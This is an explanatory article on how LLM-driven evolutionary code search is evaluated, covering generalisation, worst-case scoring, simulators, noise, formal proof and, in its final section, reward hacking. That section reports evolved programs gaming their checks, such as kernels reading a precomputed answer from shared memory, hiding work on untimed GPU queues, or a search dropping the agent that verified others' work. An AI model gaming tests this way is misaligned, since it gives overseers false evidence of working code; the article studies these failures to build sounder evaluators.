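When the search rewarded the average gain over the baseline, the evolved programs did 29.8% better on average but worse on 7.5% of the streams of requests. Nearly all the losses were on short streams, where the programs turned down low-value requests to wait for better ones and the stream ended before any came. So an evolved program can do worse on a noticeable share of ordinary workloads, even without an adversary. But on a second task, packing virtual machines onto servers, programs evolved for the average beat the baseline even over their worst 5% of cases.

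### How well evolved programs generalise

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) evolved GPU programs for scientific and cryptographic tasks, then ran each on one configuration that the search had never used. Of the 53 programs that had sped up by at least 5% during the search, 37 also did so on the new configuration. Of the other 16, Gallego's table of failures lists ten as slower than the starting program and two as giving wrong answers, so 12 of the 53 (23%) did worse than the starting program. Most of the failed programs treat the tested settings as special cases, which comes close to exploiting the test, but Gallego attributes three failures to ordinary overfitting.

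One of these cases involved sorting numbers into buckets. The search used evenly spread numbers, while the new data put a large share into a few buckets, where updates had to queue. One program's speed-up fell from 6.87 times to 1.02. Another's fell from 8.36 to 1.18 but still counts as a success, so the success rate doesn't reflect some large losses. Some gains did survive big changes. On another task, programs ran 4.8 to 27 times as fast as the original in a new configuration that used a different number system.

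Programming contests use private tests for final judging. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) ran these tests on programs from four frameworks. Two of the frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The comparison covered only 30 combinations of run and problem, so the exact rates are uncertain.

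Evolved hardware designs did better. *Agentic Architect* (2026) describes evolved rules for processors, including rules for which data to remove from a full cache. The search for cache rules used 58 recorded workloads, and the test used 155 others. On the search workloads, the best evolved rule gave a speed-up of 6.0%, and the best human rule gave 5.9%. On the test workloads, the same rules gave 2.4% and 1.7%. The human rule lost more than the evolved one, which suggests that the new workloads offered less to gain. The rule that ranked second among evolved rules in the search came first in the test, with 4.0%, so choosing by search score alone would have missed the best rule.

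Studies of classic scheduling and packing problems also disagree. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports that its lead over OpenEvolve held on every unseen problem set. In *SimpleEvol* (2026), stronger language models produced better schedulers for randomly generated problems, but the pattern changed on a well-known benchmark. *MOSAIC* (2026) cites earlier benchmarking in which evolved rules generalised poorly beyond the kind of problem used in the search.

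These results support the critics' claim that a high score can hide a worse program. They don't show that evolved programs are fragile in general, because most of the GPU and hardware gains held up. The difference probably comes from how much the workloads vary and how many kinds of workload the search includes.

### Longer code

Zhou and colleagues also worry about complexity. A program ten times as long contains more assumptions, and engineers find it harder to tell what will break it. This is a good argument that longer programs are harder to inspect, but there is only weak evidence that evolved code always grows or that longer code generalises worse.

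Pelleriti and colleagues tracked program length in 121 runs. On mathematical problems, the median program grew to 1.33 times its original number of lines. On contest problems, where the starting programs were already long, the length hardly changed. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a longer search, with 200 model calls instead of 45, shortened the program from 80 lines to 59 and increased its success rate from 40% to 70%. Engram's tenfold growth on Prism is therefore far from typical.

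*Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026) tested complexity more directly, using programs that detect false statements by language models. It asked for formulas with at most three features. An open model from OpenAI complied, while Claude models used 10 to 30. The search scored programs on one dataset, yet the longer formulas did better on average over that dataset and eight others. This advantage did not extend to a different task, where many of the evolved programs did worse than simple existing methods. What the search tested programs on seems to matter more here than their length. OpenEvolve's Prism program also supports this conclusion, since it overfits despite being only 66 lines long.

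### Searching for the worst case

If the average hides bad cases, adding harder workloads to the evaluator is an obvious remedy. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) describes a search that gives the language model examples of inputs on which a Microsoft traffic-routing program does badly. These inputs were generated only for the original program, so they could miss new faults in its successors. *RAISE* (2026) updates its collection of hard inputs as the programs evolve. It still ranks programs by their average over the collection, because ranking by the worst input let a few outliers dominate the search.

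Karimi and colleagues changed the score instead. Their framework, TAILOR, runs the evolved program and the baseline on the same workloads and calculates $\Delta$, the evolved program's cost minus the baseline's. It averages $\Delta$ over the worst 5% of workloads, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose there are 100 workloads and the five worst differences are −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2. Their average is −0.4, so the program passes even though it does worse than the baseline on two workloads.

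A negative value has a useful consequence. Let $H'$ and $H$ be the costs of the evolved program and the baseline, and let $\text{OPT}$ be the lowest possible cost. Since $H' - \text{OPT} = (H - \text{OPT}) + \Delta$, and the worst-5% average of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the worst-5% averages,

$$\text{CVaR}(H' - \text{OPT}) \le \text{CVaR}(H - \text{OPT}) + \text{CVaR}(\Delta).$$

If $\text{CVaR}(\Delta)$ is negative, the evolved program's worst shortfalls are smaller on average than the baseline's. Checking this doesn't require calculating the best possible solution, which would take far too long for large problems. A negative value also means the program is better than the baseline on average, because the mean of $\Delta$ cannot be higher than the mean of its worst 5%.

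On the Azure requests, the choice of score made a large difference:

| What the search rewarded | Average gain | Streams worse than baseline | Average result on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Average gain, with hard streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| RAISE | 35.5% | 7.4% | 8.6% worse |
| The point where the worst 5% begins | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
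| Average over the worst 5% (TAILOR) | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |
| None (human-designed rule) | 6.2% | 0% | 2.4% better |

Adding hard inputs did not help, because the search could still offset losses on them with gains elsewhere. TAILOR almost eliminated the losses but lost more than half of the average gain. Its programs limit how many requests they reject, much as the human-designed rule does. On virtual-machine packing and choosing server locations, however, TAILOR also produced larger average gains than a search that rewarded the average.

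To certify a program, Karimi and colleagues test it on about 28,000 new workloads and allow for bad cases that the sample may have missed. For 99% confidence, their upper limit on $\text{CVaR}(\Delta)$ is

$$U = \frac{(0.05 - \varepsilon)\,C + \varepsilon M}{0.05},$$

where $C$ is the average of $\Delta$ over the worst $0.05 - \varepsilon$ of the sample, $M$ is the largest loss possible on any workload, and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.009. The calculation thus assumes that nearly a fifth of the worst cases are as bad as they could possibly be. The program earns a certificate only if $U$ is still negative. Of 35 runs on seven problems, 24 succeeded. On one problem, which involved packing items as they arrive, all five runs failed.

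The certificate applies only to workloads like those in the sample, so a change in demand requires a new test. As the example with five differences shows, a certified program can still do worse than the baseline in rare cases.

### Is "never worse" a fair standard?

Human-written programs often fail this standard too. Karimi and colleagues tested human-designed alternatives known for robustness. On traffic routing and virtual-machine packing, these did worse than the same baselines when averaged over their worst 5% of cases. Zhou and colleagues did not run AIChilles on human-written replacements, so their study cannot show whether evolved programs have more hidden weaknesses than an engineer's rewrite would. That comparison would be fairly easy, since many of the baselines have published successors.

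For some problems, though, the standard is easy to meet. If a program has all the data before it starts, it can compute both its own answer and the baseline's and return the better one. Several of TAILOR's programs do this, so their answers can never be worse than the baseline's. The same method is possible for Prism and load balancing. If an operator also set a time limit and switched to the human program after a crash, they could guard against most of the failures that AIChilles found on these tasks, though this would take some extra computing. Programs that must act as requests arrive can't use this method, because they can't take back an earlier decision.

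Running time is harder to guarantee from tests. TAILOR rejects slow candidates during the search, but most of its programs for choosing server locations exceeded the 5-millisecond limit on new workloads. A mathematical proof could cover every workload. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) describes language models that propose algorithms and prove limits on their running time in Lean, a proof checker. However, these algorithms are evolutionary search methods rather than schedulers or load balancers.

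## What a score proves: methods of validation

A score records how one program did on particular workloads, under the assumptions built into the evaluator. Any wider claim, such as that the program is faster in a real data centre or correct on every input, needs more evidence. The main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
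|---|---|---|
| Simulator score | The program beats the baseline in a simplified model, on the workloads used in the search | Whether the model is accurate, and whether the gain carries over to other workloads |
| Held-out workloads | The gain carries over to similar workloads that the search never used | Other kinds of workload, and errors in the simulator |
| Repeated runs | The gain is larger than chance variation | Any error that is the same in every run |
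| Test on the real system | The gain exists on actual hardware and software | Untested workloads and later changes to the system |
| Formal verification | The program meets a stated specification on every input the specification covers | Whether the specification is right, and anything it omits, often including real running time |

The order is only rough, because a proof can cover every input but only in a mathematical model of the machine, while a real test covers a few inputs on the actual machine.

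### How the scoring formula can decide the winner

Even an accurate evaluator usually has to combine several measurements into one number, and the weights can determine which program wins. Suppose two servers receive four jobs, and the program must spread them evenly. A greedy rule gives each job to the less loaded server and takes 1 time unit to run. A zigzag rule, like the one in the evolved load balancer, ignores the loads and takes 0.25. Balance is the average load divided by the maximum load, and the score is

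$$\text{score} = w \times \text{balance} + \frac{1-w}{1+\text{time}}.$$

On an even workload, with jobs of 8, 7, 6 and 5, both rules give each server a load of 13. On a lopsided workload of 10, 1, 1 and 1, greedy puts all the small jobs on the other server from the large one, for loads of 10 and 3. Zigzag puts the last small job on the same server as the large one, for loads of 11 and 2.

| Workload | Rule | Balance | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.95 |
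|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Greedy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Even | Zigzag | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Lopsided | Greedy | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Lopsided | Zigzag | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Zigzag wins on the even workload with either weight. On the lopsided one, it wins at $w = 0.5$ but loses at $w = 0.95$, and the result switches at about $w = 0.84$. Over a mix of the two workloads at $w = 0.95$, zigzag has the higher average score as long as fewer than about 27% are lopsided.

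Even the unit of time can change the result. If the times are in seconds and somebody records them in milliseconds, they become 1,000 and 250. The time term then almost vanishes, and greedy wins on the lopsided workload even at $w = 0.5$.

A score based on what the operator cares about avoids some of this, because nobody has to choose a weight. One such score is the total time to assign and finish the jobs, if job sizes are in the same units as assignment time. On the even workload, the total is 14 for greedy and 13.25 for zigzag. On the lopsided one, it is 11 for greedy and 11.25 for zigzag.

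The Berkeley load-balancing evaluator gives equal weight to balance and speed. For the table-reordering task, the formula in the December study by Cheng and colleagues gives 0.95 to the share of text the model can reuse and 0.05 to running time. The description next to the formula calls it an equally weighted average, perhaps because an earlier version was. The 0.95 weighting makes more sense, since text reuse determines the larger expense. The time term is worth at most 0.05, so no speed-up can make up for losing more than about five percentage points of reuse. With equal weights, a large speed-up could make up for a much larger loss.

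### When a simulator is good enough

A simulator doesn't have to predict real performance exactly. If it halves every running time, it still ranks the programs correctly. The harmful errors are those that favour one kind of program over another, because a search will tend to find programs of the favoured kind.

The transaction-scheduling simulator, for example, assumes that every database operation takes one unit of time. Suppose the longest chain of operations that must run one after another contains ten reads in schedule A, and four reads and four writes in schedule B. The simulator calculates a total time of 10 for A and 8 for B, so B appears faster. If a write really takes three times as long as a read, A still takes 10 units but B takes 16, so A is faster.

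One score can also mix good and poor evidence. In the load-balancing task, the evaluator can time the program directly, but it has to use a short model of an AI service to estimate how evenly the GPUs share the work. The speed-up is therefore better established than the claim that balance stays the same.

Researchers can check a simulator by running several very different programs in both the simulator and the real system and comparing the rankings. The Berkeley database study did this with existing policies and then with evolved ones. The check needs to include evolved programs because a simulator can be accurate for the programs people usually write but inaccurate for the unusual ones that a search finds.

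### Cascades and their errors

Cheap early tests in a cascade can cut costs a lot. Suppose a quick test costs $1, a full test costs $100, and there are 1,000 candidates. Fully testing them all costs $100,000. If the quick test passes 20%, only 200 candidates need the full test, and the total is $1,000 + 200 × $100 = $21,000.

The saving depends on the quick test rejecting the right candidates. A small workload cannot show the advantage of a program that is better only on large ones, and a noisy test can reject a good candidate by chance, as GEPA's small batches did on the network task. These mistakes go unnoticed in a cascade because rejected candidates never get the full test. Running the full test on a random sample of them would provide an estimate of how many good programs the cascade loses.

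The opposite mistake, letting a bad candidate pass the quick test, is less serious. It uses one full test, which can then reject the candidate. It therefore makes sense to set a low pass mark for the quick test unless full tests are extremely resource-intensive.

### Searching for a cheap evaluator

Some newer systems, such as DuoDiscover (October 2026), also search for the cheap test itself. *Janus* (2026) describes another, designed for scientific problems in which each real evaluation is expensive. A language model writes a short program that predicts the outcome of the real test. The program can contain adjustable numbers, such as the coefficients of an equation or the threshold in a rule, which the system fits to the real outcomes collected so far.

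When new real outcomes arrive, the system can refit the numbers in the evaluator without having the language model rewrite the code. From time to time, it also evolves the code by having the model write a new evaluator based on some earlier ones, information about the task and the real test, and diagnostics from the real outcomes. As in the Berkeley database study, one loop improves the solutions and another improves the evaluator.

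Replacing a real test with a cheaper evaluator fitted to past outcomes can save a great deal of money, but the evaluator must also be validated. The first check is whether it ranks new candidates in the same order as the real test. A good fit to the past outcomes is not enough, because the evaluator was fitted to them.

Kendall's τ is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five candidates form ten pairs, so if the two tests agree on nine, τ is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$. Even with a τ this high, the tests could disagree on the order of the top two candidates, and the search would then pick the wrong program. Agreement among the best candidates therefore matters more than the overall figure.

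The choice of candidates for real tests can also hide errors. If only candidates that score well on the approximate evaluator get a real test, nobody discovers the good ones it underrates. Some candidates for real tests should therefore be picked at random. The final program also needs real tests that were not used to fit the evaluator, since the search may have chosen a program that scores well because of the evaluator's errors.

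### Held-out workloads

To reduce overfitting in the spot-instance task, Cheng and colleagues used 30% of the recorded workloads for feedback during the search. They reported final results on the full set.

The full set appears to include the 30% of workloads used in the search, so the result is not a pure held-out test. Suppose the average saving is 10% on those workloads and 6% over the full set. The saving on new workloads would then be about 4.3%, since $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 4.3 \approx 6$. The actual difference may be much smaller, but reporting the two groups separately would have shown it.

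Variety matters as well as quantity. The same study found that performance suffered when the search used only one pattern of spot-instance availability. More recordings of that pattern would not have helped much. A deliberate search for workloads that an algorithm handles badly, like the one AIChilles runs, covers cases that a random sample would probably miss.

Held-out workloads also stop being an independent test once they are used to choose a program, as when a researcher tests 20 evolved programs on them and publishes the best. The same happens more slowly when a whole field keeps tuning its methods to one public benchmark. In either case, the final program needs to be tested on workloads that nobody has used to choose programs or tune methods.

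### How selection turns noise into apparent progress

Many evaluators give a slightly different score each time, because running times vary or because a language model produces different answers. Picking the highest score then favours lucky candidates. Suppose a search produces 100 candidates that are all equally good, with a true score of 60, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 100 such measurements is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will appear to score about

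$$60 + 2.5 \times 2 = 65.$$

The search seems to have gained five points, although all the candidates are equally good. On a new test, the winner will score about 60. With 1,000 candidates, the best would appear to score about 66.5, so a longer search produces a larger false gain.

Real candidates do differ, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the measurement error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and both are normally distributed, the genuine share of the lead is on average

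$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, only a fifth of the winner's apparent gain is genuine. The best of 100 candidates appears to score 65.6, but its true score is about 61.1. If the evaluator averages ten measurements of each candidate, the error falls to $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$, and the winner appears to score 63.0 with a true score of about 62.1. Averaging lowers the reported gain but selects a better program.

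The effect can also misdirect a search while it runs. A mediocre candidate that scored 65 by luck may stay at the top of the archive and serve as a parent many times, while a better candidate with an accurate score of 62 is used less often. Retesting the current leader occasionally would correct this with few extra evaluations.

### The agent-scaffold experiment

Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in searches for agent scaffolds. The scaffolds used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to answer questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers compared ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS and independent random sampling. They took each method's best scaffold on the 2024 questions and tested it on the 2025 questions.

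The baseline was a majority vote, which involves no search: the model answers the same question five or ten times, and the most common answer is used. Each scaffold was evaluated three times on the question set. From the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10% for the scaffolds from all three searches and by about 5% for the majority votes. On the 2025 questions, every scaffold that the searches selected did worse than the majority votes.

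The 2025 questions may have been harder, and the drop for the majority votes roughly indicates how much harder. To separate this from noise, the researchers ran the chosen scaffolds ten more times. Accuracy was lower than before even on the 2024 questions used in the searches. Those questions were the same, so the original scores must have been partly luck. Random sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 chance of beating a run of the random-sampling scaffold.

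Reliable scores are expensive because one evaluation of a scaffold typically costs between $1 and $10. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would take more than 60 evaluations of each question, over 20 times the usual three. They recommend a cascade that re-evaluates only the top scaffolds. They estimate that re-evaluating the top 20% would cost half as much as using the larger test for every scaffold. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since three runs for every scaffold and ten more for a fifth of them average five runs each, compared with ten for the larger test.

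They also propose choosing by the *probability of dominance*, the chance that a single run of one scaffold would beat a single run of every alternative. They argue that an average can mislead. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time. The second has a higher average, 20.8%, but usually loses. The better choice depends on the use, though. Someone who runs the scaffold thousands of times and cares only about the total number of correct answers should still prefer the one with the higher average.

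With the cascade and this new rule, random sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as a majority vote of ten. Better evaluation fixed much of the problem, but the result did not show that the search was worthwhile, since a majority vote takes a few lines of code.

### Repeating the search as well as the test

Testing one evolved program many times shows how good that program is, but not how well the framework would do if it were run again. *AT-AT* (2026), a paper on a system that improves AI agents' tools, separates two sources of variation. Evaluation noise makes the same agent succeed on one attempt and fail on another, even with the same model, tasks and settings, and a crash in the test equipment can add to it. Optimiser noise makes two searches with the same set-up produce different programs. *AT-AT* recommends repeating the whole process, from the search to the final test.

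The Berkeley results show how large the variation between searches can be. On Cloudcast with GPT-5, OpenEvolve's mean cost over three runs was 927, with a standard deviation of 171. ShinkaEvolve's was 955, with a standard deviation of 125. The gap of 28 is far smaller than the variation within either framework, so three runs cannot establish which is better.

Researchers need repeated searches to show that one framework is better than another, because results can vary between runs. A company that needs only one good program can accept this variation, run the search several times and keep the best result after a fresh test.

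### Tests on the real system

A test on the real system removes the simulator's assumptions, but it still covers only particular workloads, and the size of the gain depends on what the researchers measured. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a test on Google's Agent Development Kit. This toolkit for building AI agents has nearly 800 source files and 17,000 automatic tests. A model looked for slow code for 11 hours without supervision. Preparing a long in-memory session then took about 40% less time, and a first import of the package became 21% faster.

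The 40% applies to one step. If that step took a tenth of the time a user waits, the user would see a 4% improvement. The engineers also used their own judgement alongside measured speed and a large set of tests, rejecting four of the model's optimisations in review and releasing two. A trial in production gives stronger evidence, because the workloads come from real users.

### Proving that a program is correct

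A program that fails on one random input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If a program passes all of $n$ random tests, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. The result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way.

Two quantum computing projects from late 2026 show the difference between testing and proof. A quantum program is a series of operations, called gates, on qubits, the quantum version of bits. Most useful quantum programs are too large for today's quantum computers, and ordinary computers cannot simulate them, so evaluators for them are hard to build.

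The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* describes a search in which Claude Mythos 5 redesigned eight routines. An evaluator checked each design on samples of inputs and scored it by multiplying its qubit count by its gate count. Passing these checks is evidence that a design works, but not proof. For one routine, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready*, the new design reserves 19 temporary qubits instead of 665 but fails about once in 10,000 times on the inputs studied. That may be a good trade, but a user with different inputs would have to check the failure rate again.

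Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, required a proof instead. They work at Google and built a library for quantum programs in Lean, the proof checker. It expresses correctness as a *Hoare triple*, which consists of a condition that holds before the program runs, the program, and a condition that must hold afterwards. A simple example from ordinary programming is

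$$\{x \ge 0\}\quad x := x + 1\quad \{x \ge 1\}.$$

The proof works backwards from the final condition. The condition $x \ge 1$ holds after the program adds 1 to $x$ if $x + 1 \ge 1$ held before, which is the same as $x \ge 0$. The proof for a long program repeats this step for each instruction, from last to first. The library can also be used to prove limits on how many qubits and gates the program needs.

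Researchers first write a specification that states what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses, leaving gaps for the program, the claimed resource use and the proofs. Teams of Gemini 4 agents fill these gaps, using Lean's error messages to correct their attempts. The teams share verified solutions, useful partial proofs and failed approaches through a wiki, and criticise one another's ideas at scheduled conferences. A separate program checks each submission against a frozen copy of the specification, because agents could otherwise make a proof easier by changing the theorem.

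For four of the five problems, the cost is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are especially expensive on error-corrected quantum computers:

| Problem | Earlier cost | Verified cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating arcsin | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290-fold |
| How fusion fuel slows alpha particles | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold |
| How a light-sensitive molecule moves | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold |
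| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold |

The fifth problem was to find all the marked items in a list, making several queries at once. The new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries.

Most of the arcsin gain did not depend on formal verification. The agents first searched only a restricted type of circuit that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, which brought the cost down to 4.15 × 10⁵, 260 times lower than the earlier figure. The researchers then lifted the restriction and relied on proofs, which allowed a more efficient way to look up stored numbers and cut the cost by another 11%. It makes sense to use a fast test first where one exists, and to leave proof for designs that the test cannot handle.

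The fusion problem needed proof throughout. The largest improvement came from calculating the forces between particles on a grid of positions, where the program can use the rule that at most two electrons, with opposite spins, can occupy the same point. This cuts the number of steps in the main procedure by a factor of 12.8, although each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates. Together with a reduction from 5,650 to 4,338 qubits, this accounts for nearly all of the 11.8-fold gain.

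### What a proof leaves out

The fusion result also depends heavily on its specification, which requires the program to be accurate only for electron states that physics allows. The saving relies on this restriction, which is legitimate because the other states never occur. If the researchers had excluded some states that do occur, the proof would still have passed, but the program could have given wrong answers about real fuel. Shirobokov and colleagues say that people need to review only the specification, which is much less work than reviewing the program, but they have to review it correctly.

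Incomplete specifications are a risk in ordinary systems too. A specification for a transaction scheduler might require that no transaction appears twice and that no conflicting transactions overlap, but an empty schedule meets both conditions. Somebody has to remember to require every transaction to appear. CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs* reports that Google DeepMind has published its specifications along with the library and solutions, so outsiders can look for such omissions.

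A proved gate count also doesn't establish a quantum program's running time. The resources the program actually needs depend on measurements, error correction, the order of operations and how the hardware connects its qubits, as The Vanguard USA notes of the similar measure in the Anthropic project. A program can remain impractical even after a large reduction in its score. Dividing the fusion program's score by its 4,338 qubits gives about 100 billion T gates a run, while researchers expect early error-corrected machines to perform roughly a million operations.

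Proof is easiest when the original program can serve as the specification. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that when AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, the new version had to pass verification that it still worked correctly. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so only a mathematical argument can cover every case.

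A proof can show that a scheduler or load balancer places every job and never exceeds a certain number of steps. It generally cannot show that the program will save money next month, because the savings depend on which jobs arrive. Such a claim needs either an assumption about future workloads, which may be wrong, or measurements from the system in use.

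## When programs exploit the evaluator

An evaluator can also be wrong about the workloads it does include. If it gives a high score to a program that has not done the task, the search keeps that program and builds on it. This is reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intent to cheat. Suppose each candidate has a probability $p$ of setting off a flaw that raises its score. The chance that at least one of $n$ candidates does so is

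$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 200, an engineer who tries five programs has a 2.5% chance of accidentally finding the flaw. A search has a 39% chance with 100 candidates and a 99% chance with 1,000. The candidate that exploits the flaw then becomes the top scorer, so the framework is likely to show it to the model as an example to improve on.

Overfitting differs from reward hacking because an overfitted program does the real task on the workloads used in the search and only does worse on others. If the objective is badly chosen, a program can earn its score legitimately while the score measures the wrong thing, as when transaction schedulers became slow because the score didn't include the schedulers' running time. More varied workloads reduce overfitting, and a new scoring formula corrects the objective, but reward hacking requires fixing the test. In practice the categories overlap,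 and researchers don't always agree on how to classify a program.

The problem is much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from decades of evolutionary computation. In one, GenProg, a system that repaired software bugs by evolving the code, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

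### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined a language model with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run on GPUs. Its tasks came from KernelBench, a public set of 250 problems in which a kernel must match the output of a PyTorch program and run faster. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

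People outside the company reran the published kernels within days and got very different results. One kernel with a reported speed-up of 150 times was three times slower than PyTorch. The evaluator had calculated the right answer first and left it in the GPU's memory. A kernel that did little of the work could pass the correctness check by returning memory that still held this answer.

Sakana confirmed that the search had bypassed the check in some cases and had also exploited flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The original evaluator checked every kernel for correctness, but it ran the reference program and the candidate where they could share memory. The company strengthened the evaluator and promised to revise its paper. That September, Robert Lange (ShinkaEvolve's lead author) and colleagues published robust-kbench, a benchmark with harder tests.

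### Shortcuts in the Berkeley tasks

The Berkeley group ran into this problem when trying to improve a team of AI agents that write software. A language model counted the failures in the agents' work, such as poor coordination or faulty checking, and the score was $1/(1+F)$, where $F$ is the number of failures. For example, a team with four failures, three of them in checking, scores 0.2. If the team stops checking its work, only one failure remains and the score rises to 0.5.

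Cheng and colleagues ran three searches for better designs of a team of agents, each with a different amount of freedom. When the search could change the agents' roles and communication, the team's success rate on a separate programming benchmark rose from 40% to 47%. When it could add new checking steps, the rate reached 53%. When it could also change the number and types of agents, it removed the agent that verified the others' work, and the rate fell to 30%. The benchmark revealed the problem because it measured whether the finished software worked.

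Some candidates in this task also scored well by skipping a stage. The October study by Cheng and colleagues describes the skipped stage as part of the evaluation in one place and as a required part of the algorithm in another. The second description would fit the missing verifier.

Other tasks had cruder loopholes. One load balancer spread the work evenly by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, until the group required at least one copy of each expert. A Cloudcast candidate cut costs by 90% because it didn't send some of the data. This happened when the model could rewrite the whole file, as did the deletion of the memory limit in Prism. Cheng and colleagues found that full rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and more subtle. They advise starting with small edits, limiting how many lines can change at once, and removing code that the search doesn't need before allowing full rewrites.

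### A count of failures, and how far to trust it

For the October study, the group had a language model classify failures in 420 traces, which are records of what happened during a search.

| Category | Share of failures | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Execution errors | About a third | Code that does not compile or fit the evaluator, or that exceeds limits on time, memory or model calls |
| Search failures | About half | Settling too early on one approach, repeating near-identical programs, making random or contradictory edits |
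| Algorithm failures | The remainder, about a sixth | Ignoring constraints, making shallow changes, overfitting, reward hacking |

Reward hacking is one of four types in the smallest category, so it accounts for less than a sixth of the failures. However, an undetected hack looks like a success, so it would not appear in the table.

The classification also depends on the language model's judgement. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the code of 453 kernels that had passed stricter tests and still beat PyTorch. Claude flagged 14 as hacks and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, but they agreed on only six of these. The two models gave the same verdict on 91% of the kernels, mainly because both considered nearly all of them legitimate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement.

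The researchers then read the six kernels and cleared two, which hard-coded a loop's length to suit the problem's size, a standard GPU technique. One of the four flags they upheld is debatable. That kernel multiplies a long row of numbers together and stops when the running product reaches exactly zero. The product would then stay at zero unless a later entry were infinite or not a valid number, so the answer is correct for all ordinary inputs, although the speed-up depends on reaching zero quickly. In explaining why it flagged this kernel, Claude wrongly predicted errors for inputs of 1 or more.

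A language model can probably reliably recognise code that doesn't compile, but it is much less reliable at telling reward hacking from overfitting or a legitimate shortcut. The Berkeley figures are therefore best read as a rough guide to the three broad categories.

### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

An evaluator that checks a mathematical object rather than a running system can also be too lenient. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve's runs on 67 problems. One cause was that some conditions, such as a function never being negative, have to hold at every point. The evaluator could test only a finite number of points, and the search found candidates that passed the test but didn't meet the condition.

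Suppose the evaluator checks a function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ equals 1 at all 11 points, but it equals −1 halfway between each neighbouring pair. A finer grid would catch this function but would still miss one that oscillates faster.

A safer test limits how quickly the function can change. If its slope is never steeper than $L$ and neighbouring points are a distance $h$ apart, the function can fall by at most $Lh/2$ on the way from a grid point to the nearest midpoint. It can't be negative anywhere in the interval if

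$$f(x) \ge \frac{Lh}{2}$$

at every grid point. For $\cos(20\pi x)$, $L$ is about 63 and $h$ is 0.1, so the values at the grid points would have to be at least 3.1. They are only 1, and the function fails.

Another cause was the use of cheap language models, whose unreliable answers the search could exploit. The search also sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions that scored well. This problem is closer to a badly chosen objective, and the remedy was a better-designed score.

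Mathematics has an advantage here because anyone can check the final object again without the original evaluator. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that uses AlphaEvolve, leaves the mathematician to design a test whose score reflects the intended mathematics, interpret the resulting constructions as conjectures or proof sketches, and supply the arguments that lead from experiments to theorems. A program that exploits a loophole can still waste a run, but trying to prove the result should usually expose the problem.

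### How common it is in GPU code

Most measurements of this behaviour come from GPU kernels. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning, which also favours high-scoring programs. Of 250 kernels from an early version, 82 (32.8%) exploited a flaw in the timing. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, but the timer measured only the main one. Kernels that moved work to another queue therefore seemed faster, giving an apparent overall speed-up of 18 times. Changing the prompt was not enough to stop this. Users on GitHub found another trick, in which a kernel returned its result before calculating it.

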